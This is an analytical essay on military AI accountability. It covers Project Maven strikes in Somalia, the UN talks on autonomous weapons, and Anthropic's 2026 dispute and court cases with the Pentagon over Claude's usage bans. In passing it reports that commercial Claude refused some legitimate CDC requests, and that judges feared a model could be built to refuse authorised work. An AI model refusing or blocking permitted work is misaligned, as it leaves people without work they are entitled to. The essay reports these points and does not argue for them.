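Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven Smart System, began in 2017. Its backers first presented it as help for analysts who had too much drone footage to process, according to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in a 2026 book that it reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm before and after that date. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, published the study on its site, and The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

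Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last column and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
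| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 times |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike. Chance could explain the higher share of strikes that harmed civilians. The rounded figures imply about 9 such strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. A difference of that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

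Maven may still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since its goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. But the rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

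The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's. Comparing those nine months with the months that followed would be fairer, though it would cover fewer strikes. The recording method may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, another group, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019.

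Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they are also consistent with the software making each strike slightly safer while the new rules made strikes more dangerous.

The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. US Africa Command had earlier disputed how many civilians its strikes had harmed. Somaliland Current reported that by early 2020 the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018.

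The El Buur strike took place after the military introduced Maven, but its known failures were human. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes a military review in which analysts felt pressed to strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. The investigation nevertheless found that staff had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven was used in this one.

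Engineers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the landscape was not new to the software. The models may have been immature. Manson reports that the first generation detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. If the people who sent Maven there had seen similar results, they were depending almost entirely on analysts to correct its errors.

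Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of making mistakes there "weren't as high". The risk to a Somali family below the drone was no lower, though the risk to the military may have been. It is unclear who decided that strikes could rely on Maven's detections, or what that person knew about their accuracy. Nobody is publicly known to have been held accountable for a death in a Maven-assisted strike in Somalia.

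A case from Syria suggests that better detection would not have removed the danger. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, later told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would have counted as a success in a test of its accuracy, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people inside as enemies.

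Maven's early software labelled objects in video but did not fire weapons, so Directive 3000.09 would almost certainly not have required senior officials to review it. The rules therefore let the military use it to support strikes without a named official having to state which tasks it was fit for.

### Designers, authorisers and integrators

One way to close this gap is to hold the people who design and authorise a system accountable for the errors it leads to. They have months to think, while an approver may have minutes, and they usually know more about the tests than the commander does. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. A commander can hardly have good grounds for that confidence without evidence from the designers and testers.

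But designers and officials do not choose every later use. If they were accountable for whatever commanders did with a system, a general who ignored a clear warning could shift the blame to whoever gave it. Designers and officials might also protect themselves by attaching so many warnings that nobody read them. It would be fairer to hold them accountable for a short written statement of scope, covering where and on which targets the system works, how often it is wrong there, and what the approver must check. The official would be responsible for the statement's accuracy, and the commander for staying within it.

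This division leaves out the integrators, the companies or military teams that connect developers' software to the users' data, screens and procedures. In the river town, whoever combined the image software with the target database decided that a match between the two should push the pipe truck up the list. The engineers who built the software and the analysts who kept the database did not make that decision.

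Maven had a similar structure. Several contractors helped train its detection models, while Palantir's Maven Smart System combined many sources of data on one screen. Shabibi calls the screen and the models the two most revolutionary parts of the programme. An integrator in this position may be the only party that knows both what the models were tested on and what the users want to do with them. It could make the screen show the age of a database entry, or a warning that a model had not been tested in towns.

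Integrators should be responsible for how they combine and present information, and for passing on limits they know about. They should not be blamed for a limit that a developer hid from them. To tell these cases apart, investigators need records of the model version, its training data and its settings at the time of the strike. Lugo and Davis found the guidance on tracing models especially weak. This makes it harder to hold anyone responsible except the approver, whose name is likely to be in the strike log.

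A supplier can also try to limit the uses of its product by contract, as Anthropic did with its AI model Claude, but the customer may refuse the terms.

### Human responsibility in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles that are not legally binding. One says that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, from development to use. This supports considering the responsibility of people other than the approver, but it does not establish which of the people involved should answer for a particular death.

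The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with agreement to spend two years working out an international instrument on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

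Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument. Because the convention works by consensus, a few determined states have a great deal of power over the wording. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

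The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. In October, 163 states had called for one in a UN General Assembly committee. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would come close to addressing the use of a system outside its scope, because a weapon that is predictable over open sea may be unpredictable in a town. Under such a ban, states would have to regulate where an army uses a weapon as well as how engineers build it.

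Even a binding treaty might not apply to software like Maven. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the definition used in the talks covers only a single system that both selects a target and strikes it. Unless the experts widen the definition, the new rules could apply to a Harpy that finds and attacks a radar by itself, but not to an army that bombs people's homes from a list like Lavender's.

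## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over unsuitable uses

Anthropic sells Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, on terms that came to include bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Anthropic kept these two bans, and in early 2026 the government declared the company a risk to national security. Although no strike had gone wrong, Anthropic, as the supplier, had told a possible deployer in advance and in writing that its system did not suit a task.

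### From Claude Gov to "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always contained the two bans.

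That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email until early March.

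At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses within three days, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

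Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a social media post the same day that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. He also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. So neither side publicly sought the two uses, but they disagreed about whether a supplier's contract should rule them out.

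On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Three days later Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

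### The technical reason and the moral one

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different kinds of reasons for the two bans. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not reject such weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

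Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about what AI should be used for. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, and Amodei thought the law had not yet adapted to this.

If Claude became more accurate than trained crews at telling soldiers from civilians, the technical objection would lose most of its force, but the objection to surveillance would become stronger because a more capable model would be better at surveillance. Only the technical objection is a claim that the system does not suit the task.

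Anthropic partly mixed its technical reasons with reasons based on its values. It gave a technical warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" on both subjects. This made the technical warning easier to dismiss, and Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's position as "ideological whims". An official who dislikes a company's politics still has to find out whether its claim about reliability is true.

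The public version of the warning also lacked detail, with no error rate or test results. Amodei gave Michael a more detailed explanation by email, and wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin's order does not reproduce the details.

### The case for letting the military decide

Soldiers and officials, rather than Anthropic's executives, answer for the use of force. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. A commander with a minute to stop an incoming missile could not do that. Restrictions can also accidentally obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the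 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

The government could also argue that a clause allowing only lawful uses already covers Anthropic's technical concern. An attack with a system too unreliable to verify its targets would probably breach the duty to take precautions, so the clause would rule it out. But the Pentagon would judge for itself what is lawful, and it could not judge this well without knowing how the model fails.

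The right to choose the military's tools also doesn't entitle anyone to a particular company's product. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

In his memo, Michael argued separately that Anthropic was a security risk because it could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted this. Once the Pentagon has a model running, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before it replaces the old one.

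The government then stopped relying on that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). This worry is reasonable, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a loss of trust.

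Wei and Shu (2026) argue more generally, in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, that a supplier can shape military decisions through its usage rules, its updates and the possibility that it will withdraw, even if it means no harm. They propose making models replaceable and keeping permissions, records and final approval in software that the state controls. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it. It would reduce the military's dependence on a supplier without punishing the supplier for stating limits. However, each replacement model would make different mistakes, so somebody would have to test it on the same task again.

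### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended one designation later that month. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She read this to mean covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms.

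The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that this law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

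Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Lin noted that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is only a contract, which the company has no technical means to enforce, while Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. Neither decision depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so a commander cannot treat the September ruling as evidence that Anthropic's warning was wrong.

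The majority's reading of the law could affect other suppliers. The law covers a company that might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A manufacturer that follows the Dutch advisers' recommendation and makes a weapon switch itself off outside its tested area also controls how the weapon operates. Anthropic argues that the law now presumptively applies to every government contractor. The government could reply that it would object only to a limit that blocked something it had a contractual right to do.

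On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The military has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan in September. In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans described in Lin's order, and Michael did not explain the difference.

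### What a warning changes for the deployer

If the Pentagon later put Claude into a weapon that chose its own targets, and the weapon killed civilians, Hegseth and Michael could not claim they didn't know Claude might be unsuitable, because Amodei had told them both. They would be in much the same position as Colonel Adams, who read the memo about the launcher software's errors, except that the memo gave a figure.

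Crootof finds the warning especially credible because military contractors normally have an incentive to overstate what their products can do. This is a good argument, although Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to maintain, and Michael accused it in his memo of using the negotiations for public relations.

A deployer does not have to accept a supplier's opinion. An official who is warned, tests the system in realistic conditions and finds few errors may have better grounds for using it than an official who never received a warning. But the tests have to be large enough. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

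| Trials without a mistake | The true error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An official who overrode the warning after 20 flawless demonstrations would therefore have little evidence that the weapon was safe, and one who ran no tests would be taking the risk the supplier had described.

Warnings also go out of date. Katsas remarked at the May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different", and such change affects warnings as much as security checks. Amodei's February 2026 warning was about the models of that time. A deployer using a newer model may fairly ask whether the warning still applies, but should not assume that it has lapsed.

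Finally, a warning has to reach the person who decides whether to deploy. A contract that allows any lawful use contains nothing about where the model fails, so officials who had removed the limit would need another way to warn the general.

### What the supplier still owes

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can judge alone whether Claude suits a task, because only Anthropic knows how it trained the model and only the Pentagon knows what it uses the model for. Since Anthropic has so little access after delivery, it has to do most of its part beforehand, by disclosing the model's limits and updating that disclosure for each new version.

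A contractual ban is stronger than a warning because a customer who ignores it breaks an agreement. It still depends on the customer's honesty if the supplier cannot see how the product is used. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can work with a supplier that sets limits, though much depends on who interprets them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

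Neither company's ban on autonomous weapons clearly covers a model that recommends targets to an approver. Sources told Lyngaas that Claude had helped to flag potential targets in the Iran war. Anthropic's ban distinguishes this use from autonomous weapons because a person decides whether to strike, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that the person may catch few of the model's errors. A supplier that knows how its model fails should therefore disclose those failures for target recommendations too. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic did.

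Sparrow thought that a buyer who ignores a warning takes over responsibility from the weapon's makers. That is too generous to a supplier that expects the dangerous use and keeps delivering. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's clause, learned that a weapons team was using Claude to select targets without approval, and then sent the team an improved version, it would have knowingly contributed to that use. A supplier is much less responsible if it has a ban in force and no sign of a breach.

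Withdrawing a product can also do harm if troops depend on it. Amodei offered to keep Claude available during a transition, with the two bans in place, to avoid disrupting military operations.

### Protection from lawsuits

Courts are unlikely to make a supplier pay for a wrongful strike. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. Part of this protection comes from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), in which the US Supreme Court shielded contractors from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives contractors a reason to warn the government honestly. A general-purpose model might not meet the first,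 because the company, not the government, decides most of its design.

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. A company whose software helps to pick the wrong target in a war therefore faces little risk of losing a lawsuit brought by the victims' families, whether or not it disclosed the software's faults.

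According to Crootof, contractors make dependable products mainly because they want more contracts. The designation made that motive a weaker reason to be honest about a product's weaknesses. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet about a weakness is safer, and the next deployer might then be genuinely unaware of it.

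### Why private refusal is a poor safeguard

Crootof thinks Anthropic was right about the technology, but does not want the public to rely on companies to prevent unsuitable military uses. One company tried and suffered for it, which she calls "a warning klaxon, not a comfort". Most contractors have no incentive to refuse. A company that does refuse may be mistaken about its product, or may change its mind under new management.

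She thinks the responsibility belongs to the Pentagon. Under President Biden, it hired about 166 people to help reduce civilian harm, and she writes that it eliminated their positions under Hegseth. She wants the Pentagon to use AI only where appropriate and to redesign how it chooses targets. A company cannot do this for the military because it does not see the target files or the results of the strikes.

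A company that refuses a use also cannot stop the Pentagon from turning to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The lack of objections from those suppliers is not evidence that their models are more reliable than Anthropic's.
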